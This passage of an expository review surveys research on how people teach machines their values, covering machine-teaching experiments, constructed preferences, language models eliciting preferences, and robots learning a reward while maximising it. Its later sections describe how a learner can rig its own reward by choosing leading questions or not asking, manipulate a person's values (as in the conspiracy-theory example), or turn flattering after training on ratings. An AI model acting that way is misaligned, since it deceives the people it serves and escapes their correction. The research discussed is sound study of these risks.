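Some participants misunderstood how the robot learned, even though the instructions described the kind of rule it was looking for. One person teaching the limit gave the lowest acceptable price as well as the highest, as if the robot were looking for a range. Others added a typical price from the middle of the range. In a pilot run, one person gave the four examples the robot needed and then entered every other acceptable price. Even people who taught perfectly could be unsure. One marked the limits of the range and "hoped it figured it out".

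So the second premise, that the teacher understands the learner, can be false even after someone has explained the robot's hypothesis space to her. If she doubts the explanation, adding a typical example is reasonable. It requires only one more label, and it would help a robot that judges new cases by their similarity to old ones.

Suh and colleagues also tried to improve people's teaching by showing them sample lessons for invented targets. For example, a buyer whose limit was $20,000 could call $20,000 acceptable and $20,001 unacceptable. A computer can generate these lessons without knowing the real target. More people gave a perfect teaching set after seeing such lessons. In the range task, a step-by-step explanation with a number line and three short quizzes worked even better. But many who gave a perfect set also added examples that the robot didn't need, and some had copied the pattern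 without understanding it.

Copying works well enough for teaching a price, but a reviewer of Suh and colleagues' paper doubted that such hints would work in realistic tasks, because the computer could not describe an invented target in terms the teacher would understand. A buyer understands a price limit of $20,000, but an owner would learn little from a list of invented weights for unfamiliar features.

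### Giving people a method

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, found in four online experiments that a clear method can also help with harder rules. In the first, 160 people taught a robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. The faces had 8 or 16 features with two possible values each, and between two and eight of these features determined whether a face was of that type. For example, a face was "angry" if its brows had raised outer ends and its mouth turned down, whatever the rest looked like. An ideal teacher would need between four and ten examples, depending on the rule.

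Half the participants received no advice on how to teach, though they could earn a bonus for training the best robot with the fewest examples. The other half received these instructions:

1. Show one angry face.
2. Change everything that doesn't matter, and show the result, which is also an angry face.
3. Change one feature that does matter, and show the result as a face that is not angry. Put the feature back, and repeat this step for each of the others that matter.

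| | No advice | Step-by-step advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyed the rule | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| Conveyed it with the fewest examples possible | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Faces the robot could classify after as many examples as an ideal teacher needs | 39% | 82% |

The advice more than doubled the number of people who conveyed the rule, and it shortened the lessons, but almost half of the people who received it still failed. Of the 80, 57 said they had no trouble with the instructions, but only 17 followed them perfectly, so many must have made mistakes without noticing. People who reported trouble mostly mentioned step 3, where they had to remember the original face and keep track of which features they had already changed.

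The other three experiments, with 40 people each, tested looser advice to choose varied examples and include cases only just on one side of the boundary. This also improved teaching of the face rules, but less than the step-by-step instructions, partly because people didn't know how many examples to give. When people taught a robot to tell polar bears from other animals, the advice made the robot more accurate after five examples, though people with and without the advice ended up with almost perfect robots. The advice also improved the final accuracy of a program that learned to recognise the Greek letter alpha drawn with a mouse.

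The polar bear task also showed how a teacher's idea of a borderline case can differ from the learner's. People who followed the advice often chose a particular picture of a panda, thinking the robot might confuse it with a polar bear. But the robot compared only the colours in the pictures, and by that measure the panda was not a borderline case.

Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people teach machines as they would teach another person, starting with obvious cases and changing one thing at a time. Such lessons may suit some other learner well. Cakmak and Thomaz also describe an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which people taught a cutoff on a single scale. Most began with items from the two ends of the scale, and nobody used the strategy of showing the items on either side of the cutoff. In the car experiment, by contrast, about half of the people used this strategy for the price limit.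 One likely reason is that they knew the robot was looking for a single price limit.

### Dividing the work

Some steps that people find hard are easy for a robot. Cakmak and Thomaz used this in their 2011 experiment on mixed initiative, which had 10 people in each condition. Participants taught a rule that depended on three of six features, such as "a pink triangle on top of a square", while the other three could take any value.

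The person began by showing two objects that fitted the rule and differed in every feature that didn't matter. This left eight possible rules. The robot then asked about three objects, each with one of the shared features changed, and each answer halved the number of possible rules. An ideal teacher would have shown the same three objects, so letting the robot choose them required no extra examples.

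The robot couldn't have replaced the person in the first part. If it had changed several features at once and heard "no", it wouldn't have known which change was responsible. The person already knew which features were irrelevant and could change them all together.

Everyone who received advice on how to begin and could let the robot ask questions taught it the rule with the fewest examples possible or close to it. People in another group could also let the robot ask questions but received no advice, and they did not teach optimally. The robot asked only when the person pressed a button labelled "Any questions?". In an earlier experiment, people often found a constant stream of questions annoying and preferred to decide for themselves when the robot could ask.

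The robot can also ask first. Wang, Singla and Chen (2021), in *Teaching an Active Learner with Contrastive Examples*, study a teacher who answers each question and adds a contrasting example, such as a similar case with the opposite label. In the car example, the robot might ask about $20,000, and the buyer could reply that it is too much but $19,000 is fine. When the robot next asks about $19,500, she could reply that it is too much and so is $19,001. The robot then knows her limit after four labels instead of 14.

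Wang and colleagues prove that the best teacher of this kind needs at most 2 × TD labels in total if she can add any example. She can go through her smallest teaching set one example at a time, so even if every question the robot asks is useless, the number of labels only doubles.

Adding examples can slow the lesson if the teacher doesn't choose the best possible ones. Wang and colleagues show that always adding the example that rules out the most hypotheses can, in extreme cases, take more labels than only answering the robot's questions. In their simulations with pictures of insects, this strategy reduced the number of labels when the teacher could choose freely. When the teacher could choose only from a few cases closely related to the question, the examples mostly repeated what the robot had already learned from the answer, and the lesson usually took longer than with questions alone.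 All the teachers were programs, so the study doesn't show how well people would choose the contrasting examples.

### People who teach a reward function

Most of these experiments used simple sorting rules. Mirenzi and Admoni instead tested people on a reward function, by having 101 participants teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The participants built pairs of table settings and marked the better one in each. In two other conditions the robot chose the pairs, but the paper doesn't analyse them, so it doesn't show whether real people could halve the number of pairs needed, as the ideal teacher did in simulation.

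Mirenzi and Admoni tested whether the robot can help people choose better pairs. Each participant took turns with a simulated second teacher, whose lessons were hidden, so the participant could easily waste a turn on something the robot had already learned. In one condition, the robot began each of the participant's turns by showing a pair that reflected what it had learned and was chosen to correct the participant's likely misconceptions. By the end, its estimate of the reward function was better than when it showed nothing or only a summary of its beliefs, but the effects were small. When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from the participants' own lessons, the tailored pairs were not significantly better than the summary.

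### Language models as teachers

Choosing a good example takes effort, and some people put in more than others. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching* (2025) found that some people work out what the learner is likely to know, while others use simple rules of thumb. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), Harootonian, Ho and colleagues gave the same task to 12 language models, all from 2025 or earlier.

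In this task, a student moves down through a network of circles and collects the points in each, but knows only some of the connections between them. The teacher sees the whole network, all the points and one route taken by the student, then reveals a single connection. The best choice depends on what the student doesn't know. For example, if the student passed up a valuable circle one step away, they probably didn't know about the connection to it. A simpler strategy is to reveal whichever connection joins the circles with the most points, but the student may already know that connection or be unable to reach it.

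People's scores formed two clusters, a higher one for those who reasoned about the student and a lower one for those who used rules of thumb. Most of the language models scored close to an ideal teacher that infers the student's knowledge by Bayes' rule, and that ideal teacher also described their choices best. Harootonian and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the models reason about the student, because a sophisticated shortcut could produce the same choices.

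In some conditions, the teacher first had to mark three connections that the student probably didn't know. People taught better after this exercise, and the improvement lasted once they no longer had to do it. The models marked sensible connections too, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

Some poor teaching comes from a lack of effort or attention, and a simple exercise can partly correct it, which is encouraging for people who want to teach a machine their values. The models' high scores are less relevant because neither the models nor the people were teaching a reward function. The student already knew what every circle was worth and lacked only facts about the routes. A language model might be able to suggest good examples to a robot's owner, but it would first have to learn what she wants.

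### A target supplied by the experimenter

All of these experiments gave the teacher the target. Suh and colleagues even explained the exact limit by saying that the buyers had only $19,000 in the bank. Cakmak and Thomaz highlighted the features that mattered in each face, and the computer filled in the correct label for every example. Mirenzi and Admoni showed their participants a picture of the correct table setting.

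The teachers who failed therefore didn't fail because they were unsure what to convey. The success rates probably also overstate how well people would teach values. The third of participants who taught the price limit with two examples could take both examples from the instructions, but an owner who wants to teach her robot what to keep has to work out the boundary herself before she can show it.

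## When people cannot state their own values

When a robot is about to sort a box of old letters, its owner may be unable to tell it which ones to keep, for several reasons.

A teacher may know which letters matter but be unable to state the rule. The first premise, that the teacher knows the target, still holds, because she can pick out letters on each side of the boundary.

A person may be able to judge only individual cases. She can say at once whether a particular letter should stay, but she has never thought about where the boundary lies. Similarly, a car buyer might recognise an acceptable price without knowing that her limit is $19,000. To find the two examples that convey the limit, she would have to consider a series of prices and judge each one. The quickest way is the binary search the robot would have used, which takes about 14 judgements. The robot would still need only two examples,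 so TD ≤ AL holds, but choosing them would no longer save her any work.

Or she may have no view about a letter until somebody asks. A teaching set then has no target to identify, and two reasonable ways of asking may get different answers.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues from two decades of experiments that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. He compares such preferences to the pitches in a joke about a baseball umpire, who says "they ain't nothing till I call them".

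The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Lichtenstein and Slovic ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other was a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. When people chose between them, about half took each bet. When the same people named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

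A robot would infer that about half of these people preferred the safer bet if it learned from their choices, but that hardly any did if it learned from the prices they gave.

The economists Grether and Plott set out to discredit this result with controls for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. In later experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, the reversals disappeared. People can therefore learn to be consistent, but an owner deciding about her father's letters gets no such practice.

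Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced 90% of the reversals to the change of method and 10% to choices that contradicted one another. The main cause was that people overpriced the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that a question about money draws attention to the amount at stake, whereas a choice draws more attention to the odds.

Questions about public policy can have the same effect. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

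Slovic applies this account to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. An owner probably has a settled rule for receipts, but she may not have a settled view of a dead parent's letters.

People can also give different answers to the same moral question at different times. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated some of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 82 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on cases where nearly everybody agreed, but only 86 to 88% of the time on controversial ones. In one controversial case, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and the second only 20, but the second had waited longer and would be able to work more.

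These changes were probably not accidental, since a window asked participants to confirm each choice and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. A noisily rational person with fixed values would also sometimes change their choice when two options are nearly equal, so the changes alone don't show that people lacked a view. But Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Models of the same person from different sessions made significantly different predictions, so some people may have changed how they weighed the patients.

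### What there is to convey

Even if a person has no settled view, a robot can still learn how she answers one kind of question. In the gambling experiments, people's choices were mostly consistent with one another, so a robot could learn which of two options a person would pick. But in the road safety example, a robot that learned from choices would spend more to save lives than one that learned from the figures people filled in, and the data don't show which robot would serve people's values better.

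Conveying a value can also mean helping the person form one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic recommended this for surveys that ask what people would pay to protect the environment. They wanted survey designers to work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there", but as architects who help build a view that people can defend. The designer would take people through each aspect of the decision and then help them combine the parts. Slovic adds that different reasons can be equally legitimate if somebody has thought them through. On this account, the robot and its owner might first go through the letters together. Once she had a rule, she could teach it by example. But whoever guides her also influences what she comes to value. The philosopher Douglas MacLean raised this problem about doctors who help patients decide on treatment.

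A more modest aim is for the robot to learn which of her views are settled. It could then throw out old receipts on its own and keep asking her about letters.

Unsettled values also make it harder for the robot to choose good questions. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people whose moral preferences changed after the first few comparisons. When each case had few features, a Bayesian learner that chose its questions recovered quickly and still did better than one that asked random questions. When there were many features and the preferences changed drastically, learners that chose their questions did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. They had based their later questions on answers that no longer applied. Choosing questions also stopped helping when the simulated person's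 priorities varied widely from one answer to the next.

### Language models that ask the questions

Someone who knows her values only case by case might express them better if a machine generates the cases. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested this with a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model questions a person in ordinary words. They instructed the model, GPT-4, to write the most informative question given the conversation so far. It did not calculate a score for each possible question.

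The 388 participants each worked on one of three tasks: which online articles they would like to read, what a valid email address looks like, or when it is right to steal a loaf of bread. They had up to five minutes to convey their preferences. Some wrote a paragraph, and others answered one of three kinds of question from GPT-4:

- concrete cases, such as whether to accept a particular email address;
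- yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is ethical to steal bread to feed a starving child;
- open-ended questions, such as how hunger or poverty affects the ethics of stealing bread.

Everyone then judged a set of new cases. GPT-4 read what each person had written and estimated how likely they were to say "yes" to each case. Li and colleagues compared the probability it gave to the person's real answer with the probability it gave when it had no information about them.

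GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in six of the ten settings that Li and colleagues counted, and in seven on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs in every task. But the bread task had only about 30 people for each method, too few to establish a significant difference, so the evidence is weakest for the task closest to moral values. Participants generally found answering the questions no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

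People could type as much as they liked when answering yes-or-no questions, so they could also give reasons. One person, asked about stealing bread when the shop is closed but you can afford to pay, said no because breaking in would damage the shop. That reason also applies to cases the question didn't cover.

### Written rules and later judgements

In the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information about the person. This may be chance, but Li and colleagues also found people whose judgements contradicted the rules they had written. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

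This person may have forgotten about universities while writing, then recognised a valid address on seeing one. If so, they knew something only case by case, which would not show that they had no view until the question came up.

People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who wrote about articles rated their coverage at 5.3 on average before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. Among those who wrote about stealing bread, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. An owner may therefore stop explaining too soon because she thinks she has finished. Many people in the car experiment also stopped giving examples too soon.

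If people construct their preferences as they answer, GPT-4's questions might have changed the judgements it was meant to predict. To check, Li and colleagues compared how many people said "yes" to each test case after answering questions and after writing a paragraph, and found no shift.

The test could have missed a change in people's judgments. On any single case that divided people evenly, the two groups would have had to differ by about 20 percentage points to rule out chance. If the questions had pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no", the changes would also have cancelled out. Nobody judged the cases before the session, so the test could not detect a change that both writing and answering caused.

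An experiment with newer models did find a shift by measuring each person's values more than once. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise strangers on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. Before writing their advice on the second of three dilemmas, 150 of them discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The models were told not to recommend anything or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

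After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal values such as achievement, relative to social ones such as caring for others. The difference from the people who read the text was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, and it had almost disappeared by the next dilemma. The result shows that a short and apparently neutral conversation can change which values people put first, at least for a few minutes. It doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues' result, because the models were used to help people think through a problem, not to learn their preferences.

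### Stating a preference or showing it

People who struggle to describe what they want can often still choose. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared describing with choosing in an experiment with 267 American adults. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. They could look back at their choices while they wrote. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. The agent's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a financial reason to write good instructions.

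Claude Opus 4.5 then predicted the new choices from different kinds of information about each person:

| What the model received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

People's own written instructions improved on knowing nothing by six points and their choices by nine, so the three-point advantage of choices is large compared with either gain. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as neither choice included an obviously better lottery.

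The instructions Claude wrote closed most of the gap, so words can convey nearly everything the model could learn from the choices. People's own instructions left some of it out and were much shorter, averaging 239 characters against 1,546 for Claude's. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the instructions GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than people's own. When given Claude's instructions, GPT-5.4 did as well as Claude.

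Choices had the largest advantage over instructions for people whose preferences don't fit the standard economic theory of risk. For example, somebody may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the theory implies the preference should stay the same. The experiment could detect up to four such reversals in each person. Among people who showed none, instructions and choices worked about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and from choices by 2.6.

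Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Another possibility, consistent with Slovic's work, is that they had no general rule to describe and worked out each answer as they went. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because Claude's instructions summarised people's choices, not what they knew about themselves.

People were also bad at judging which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Each participant had to pick one method for an agent that might determine their bonus. Excluding ties, 56% picked the method that worked better for them, which was not significantly better than chance.

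### What differs besides the selector

Neither experiment shows whether the person or the machine should select, because each changes other things as well.

| | Li and colleagues | Ellis and Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Methods compared | Paragraph or GPT-4's questions | Instructions or choices |
| Who decides what to cover | The person or GPT-4 | The person or the experimenters |
| Does it adapt to earlier answers? | Only with GPT-4's questions | No |
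| Form of the information | A paragraph or a series of answers | A paragraph or choices between two options |
| How the researchers checked it | Yes-or-no judgements | Choices between two options |

GPT-4's questions may have helped because it chose good topics, because it could follow up on answers, or because short answers are easier to write than a full description. In the article task, Li and colleagues also had people label either random articles or articles that a program had picked for variety. The open-ended questions did significantly better than both. But the program worked through groups of articles in a fixed order, so it didn't adapt to people's answers either. People also never chose their own examples to label, so the study didn't test machine teaching.

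In the lottery experiment, the experimenters fixed all 26 pairs in advance, so the pairs were neither examples chosen by a person nor questions chosen by the learner. The final test also favoured the choices over the written instructions, because it consisted of more choices of the same kind. If somebody writes "always take the higher average payment" and then takes a safer lottery, the instruction counts as the mistake, though she might instead want to correct the choice. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when what they say conflicts with what they do.

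Later work leaves most of this unresolved. *TO-GATE* (2025), which trains a model to ask better questions than GATE's, tested it on users simulated by GPT-4, and Montazeralghaem and colleagues also used simulated users. Li and colleagues had found that simulated people were a useful guide to the results for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used real people, but some edited their own prompts while others answered the system's questions, so the comparison again changes both who selects and how the exchange works.

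The largest recent study with real people supports learning from behaviour, but only indirectly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated language models' answers two years earlier. In blind conversations, these people preferred a model trained on their ratings to one given a profile of them. But they liked a model trained on everybody's ratings almost as much, so most of the benefit depended little on their individual values. The profiles came from either their demographic details or GPT-4o, so the study doesn't test how well people describe themselves. The models trained on ratings also became more flattering, which people may reward in a short conversation but later regret.

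None of these studies repeats Li and colleagues' comparison on moral judgements with a current model and enough people. Either method could do better in such a study, because a stronger model may ask better questions but may also infer more from a short paragraph.

A controlled test of whether the person or the model should choose which cases the person labels would use the same learner, time limit, stock of cases and form of answer for everyone. Some people would choose their own cases, and the model would choose for the rest. Each group would need to be split in two to separate the effect of who chooses from the effect of adapting the choices along the way. Among people who choose their own cases, half would see how the model currently judges a few other cases, and half would get no feedback. Among the rest, half would get cases chosen on the basis of their own earlier answers, and half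 would get cases that had been chosen for somebody else.

The researchers would also need to check the results using different question formats, such as choices and ratings, and check them again a week later. If a person's answers agree, the researchers can measure how well each method conveyed her values. If her answers keep changing with the question format or the day, a wrong prediction may not be the fault of either the teacher or the learner.

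## When the learner's questions change the answers

The fourth premise was that a person's answers do not depend on who picks the question. If being asked changes the answer, machine teaching and active learning may convey different targets, so comparing how many examples each needs means little.

### Why a robot might seek an easy answer

Suppose a robot has to deal with a box of letters, and its reward depends on how well it carries out whatever its owner says she wants. Throwing them all away takes one trip to the bin, while keeping the ones that matter takes days, and the robot will get some of them wrong. If her answer depends partly on how the question is worded, the robot can expect a higher reward from asking "Do you still need all this old paper?" than from asking which letters she would miss. The robot has this incentive to manipulate her, even if nobody programmed it to, because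 its questions help determine the goal that its reward depends on.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Becoming a banker is easy and yields a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor yields 1. The child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother and learns nothing from her answer.

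The child would ask its mother even if doing so cost 1 point under either goal:

| | Reward if the goal is banker | Reward if the goal is doctor | Reward the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both goals, but the child compares 9 under one goal with 1 under the other.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

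A learning process, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms, is a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is everything the agent has done and observed. If the agent follows a policy π, the reward function it can expect to end up with is the average

Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) · R.

The process is unriggable if, from every point in the interaction, this average is the same for all policies. Otherwise it is riggable.

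A stricter condition is that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change. The process is then uninfluenceable:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

where μ is a possible environment. Otherwise, it is influenceable. The child's learning process can fall into any of three categories, depending on what it believes about its parents:

- If it knows that they agree but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
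- If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable but influenceable. Each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the child can't favour the easy goal. But if the parents happen to disagree, its choice of parent determines its career.
- If it knows that they disagree and who will say what, the process is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, over a large enough set of environments, any unriggable process has the same expected reward function after every history as some uninfluenceable process. An agent with an unriggable process therefore behaves as if it were learning about a fixed target, but perhaps not the one its designers intended. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss,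 it can change its goal to the other side winning. Whether or not it does, its final goal is equally likely to be a win for white or for black, so the process is unriggable. But it will make the change, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

An agent can also raise its own expected reward by not asking. In a small grid simulation, an agent could ask its parents whether to pursue a career as a banker or a doctor. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent asked neither and gave each career a probability of one half. It went straight for the banker's money, which it estimated would give an expected reward of 4.9. Its reward was −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it, when it could have been 0.9.

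### What removes the incentive

A learner that chooses questions by information gain has no incentive to seek answers that would give it an easy goal, because information gain doesn't measure how easy a goal is. Even a robot that maximizes expected reward can't expect to gain from a leading question if the goal it is learning is fixed and it correctly accounts for how the wording affects the answer.

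Suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the owner wants the letters kept or thrown away. In response to its leading question, she would say "throw away" 95% of the time if she wants them gone, and 60% of the time even if she wants to keep them. The robot has about a 78% chance of hearing "throw away", but that answer raises its belief that she wants them gone only from 50% to 61%. If she resists the wording and says "keep", the belief drops to 11%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, the average belief is still 50%, as it would be for any other question.

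The child in the example breaks this rule by treating an answer it could predict as if it settled the question. In a CIRL game, the reward parameters stay the same whatever the human says about them, so the robot gains nothing by misleading itself.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers could tell an agent to maximise the reward function that a person would have written down if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent could still write one itself, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what the person would have written. Designers must define the hypothetical situation precisely in advance. The method also conflicts with letting people correct the agent as it works, since Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

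### Choosing whom to ask

A learner can choose which person to ask without manipulating the answers. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) study a learner whose teachers all have the same values but differ in how reliable they are and how much it costs to ask them. The learner earns reward according to those shared values, though it can't observe the reward, so it gains nothing by asking a teacher who is likely to give a convenient answer.

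In the paper's example, a system recommends conferences to a student and can ask professors which of two types of paper is more relevant. Papers on applications are worth 8 and papers on benchmarks 5. If application papers were worth only 6, a different conference would be the best choice, so the right recommendation depends on the size of the difference. A professor who is always right would prefer application papers in both cases. A noisily rational one with β = 0.5 would prefer them 82% of the time if the difference is 3 and 62% if it is 1, so the less reliable professor can be more informative. But estimating these percentages takes repeated questions, and too much noise makes it impractical. The unreliable professor in the paper has β = 0.01, which makes the two percentages almost equal, at 50.7% and 50.2%.

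In simulations on 20 such problems, a system that chose which professor to ask earned more than one that chose only when to ask and was assigned a professor at random. The second system usually failed to identify the best conference.

These results don't apply when people disagree about values. If a brother and sister inherit the letters and only one wants to keep them, choosing whom to ask means choosing whose wishes count. Freedman and colleagues leave that problem to social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences. A learner may also find it hard to tell whether people disagree because they have different values or because someone made a mistake. In three well-known projects on training language models from human feedback, raters and researchers disagreed 23 to 37% of the time, and those disagreements could have either cause.

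### When the target itself changes

A fixed target removes the incentive, but being asked may also change what a person values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the machine's actions change the person's reward function as well as the state of the world. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He scores the first one at −100 by his original values, but it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. After three, the total is +100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him.

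The earlier birthday card gives a domestic version. A tidy owner scores keeping the card at −1, a sentimental one scores it at 2, and both score binning it at 0. Suppose the robot can make a tidy owner sentimental by asking about the friend who sent the card. What it should do depends on which of her reward functions counts:

- **Her final values.** The robot should ask and keep the card, for a score of 2 instead of 0. This gives it a free hand to change her. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human ratings resembles this, because people judge an answer after it has had its effect on them.
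- **Her initial values.** The robot should bin the card, even if she later becomes sentimental for reasons of her own. This can lock in values that she would have outgrown.
- **Every set of values she could come to have.** The robot may act only if all of them would score the result at least as highly as if it had done nothing. A sentimental owner would object to binning the card, so it stays on the shelf. This is safe, but often rules out doing anything useful.

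Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find a flaw in each. One uses the values a person would have developed without the machine. But a machine with that objective wouldn't help people improve their values beyond what they would have managed alone, which may be the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish help from manipulation, because the same numbers that describe Bob's conversion could describe a change that most people would welcome.

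A learner that seeks only information has no incentive to change the owner's values, but its questions may still change them by accident. The learner would then record the new values as if the owner had always held them.

### How much conversation shifts people's values

A machine built to change people's moral judgements could probably do so. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to move their rating towards the other side of the scale, and had neutral, non-moral conversations about four others.

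When people started below the midpoint, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, a change of 1.58 standard deviations by the paper's calculation. When they started above it, their average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, or 0.83 standard deviations. Both changes were still there two weeks later. Ratings did not change significantly after the neutral conversations, and people found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

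The size of the effect is uncertain. The chatbot always pushed extreme ratings towards the middle, where they tend to drift anyway when people rate something twice. The neutral acts were a poor check for this drift because their average rating began near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled the drift out. They give an immediate effect of 0.18 standard deviations for both directions combined, but the averages and spreads they report imply about 0.85.

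The neutral conversations also avoided the moral question, so they don't show that discussing it neutrally is harmless. The experiment by Rahman and colleagues is a better test, because its models discussed the dilemma itself without recommending anything. The brief shift towards personal values in that experiment was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. It came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others hardly fell. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time to think.

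Rahman and colleagues warn that values collected straight after a conversation with a model may partly reflect that conversation. They suggest measuring values beforehand, by a separate method, or again after a delay. For example, a robot could ask about the letters again a few days later, before it bins any.

People also change their minds when they think carefully, so a shift in their answers isn't always a distortion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers one way to tell the difference. It compares how people's policy views change after talking to a language model with how they change in deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue together.

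A question can also change what somebody does without changing their values. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), 12 people demonstrated tasks to a robot, sometimes after it had asked them to focus on a feature it didn't understand. After these requests, they were less careful about the other features. In one task, their behaviour on a feature involving a laptop varied 3.4 times as much as in demonstrations without a request. A robot that ignored the effect of its request could conclude that they didn't care about the laptop.

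### What teachers leave out

People who choose their own examples can distort the lesson too. An owner might teach her robot with letters from friends and leave out those from a brother she no longer speaks to. If her labels are correct, a literal learner stays unsure about the brother's letters and can ask about them. A pedagogic learner may conclude that his letters follow the same rule as the others, because a helpful teacher would have pointed out an exception.

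False labels do more damage. If she keeps every letter in front of the robot because she would like to be someone who does, her answers lead the robot to reject the rule she actually follows.

People behave differently when they know a machine is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) describes five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI to make proposals, and they rejected more unfair offers than the others did. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, reports that they did so even when they had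 nothing to gain from it.

This change in behavior could be a matter of strategy or principle. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested a version in which people could earn the most by teaching the AI to accept unfair offers. People still rejected those offers, which suggests they were acting on an intuitive sense of fairness more than a calculation. Their choices may therefore have reflected how they think a machine should behave rather than how they normally behave. Someone who wants to pass on her values may prefer the machine to learn how she thinks it should behave.

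The participants didn't choose the offers, however. They changed their behaviour because they knew they were training an AI, so the same could happen when a robot asks the questions. People who had trained the AI also kept rejecting unfair offers when they played again, even though they knew their choices would no longer train anything.
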